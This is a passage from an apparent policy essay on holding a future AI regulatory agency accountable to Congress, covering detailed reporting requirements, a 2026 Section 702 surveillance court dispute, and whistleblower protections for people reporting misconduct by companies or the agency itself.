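Regular reports to Congress could reveal that an agency was widening its grounds for refusal or treating one company worse than others. They would need to list each application, how long the agency took to decide, the reason for any refusal and every condition it attached. A count of approved projects alone would not show what the agency had demanded in return.

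A dispute over Section 702 shows how such reporting can fail. In March 2026 the surveillance court objected to search filters that let analysts find Americans' messages without the required approvals or records. According to government documents, officials review such rulings for release within 180 days, but *US Government Hiding Secret Court Ruling About How It Spies on Americans* reports that the government had not published this one when that period ended on 13 September. Meanwhile, the administration was asking Congress to renew the law.

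Homeland Security Newswire's *Why Is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?* argues that unrecorded searches would also be missing from the annual counts. The fall in the FBI's reported searches may therefore look more reassuring than it should. Legislators who rely on an agency's own figures may learn little about misconduct the agency hasn't recorded.

An AI law could have companies and evaluators send their accounts of each decision to the congressional committees without going through the agency. It could also suspend the agency's power to issue new non-emergency orders whenever a report was late. Existing orders should stay in force so that a clerical mistake doesn't lead to the release of a dangerous system. Even accurate reports won't help much if most members of Congress support the president or can't discuss what they read.

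### Protecting people who report abuse

Some improper demands would never appear in an official report, especially if they burdened a company so little that it quietly agreed. An employee who heard such a demand might be the only person able to expose it.

Anthropic's framework would require companies to have anonymous internal channels for concerns about the company's compliance and about serious dangers to the public. It would also forbid retaliation against people who report in good faith to the agency, federal authorities or other suitable recipients. To prevent state control, this protection would also have to cover people who reported misconduct by the agency, including its own staff. They would need to be able to report outside the agency, such as to a congressional committee or a court.

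Inspectors general, who investigate misconduct inside federal agencies, are a less dependable choice. President Trump dismissed more than a dozen of them in January 2025. Secrecy would also discourage people from making complaints, because someone who disclosed classified information to the wrong person could go to prison. A law could name several members of Congress from both parties who could always receive complaints, and give them their own staff with security clearances to investigate. Employees would still have to recognize that a demand was improper, which would be much easier if the law listed the demands officials could never make.
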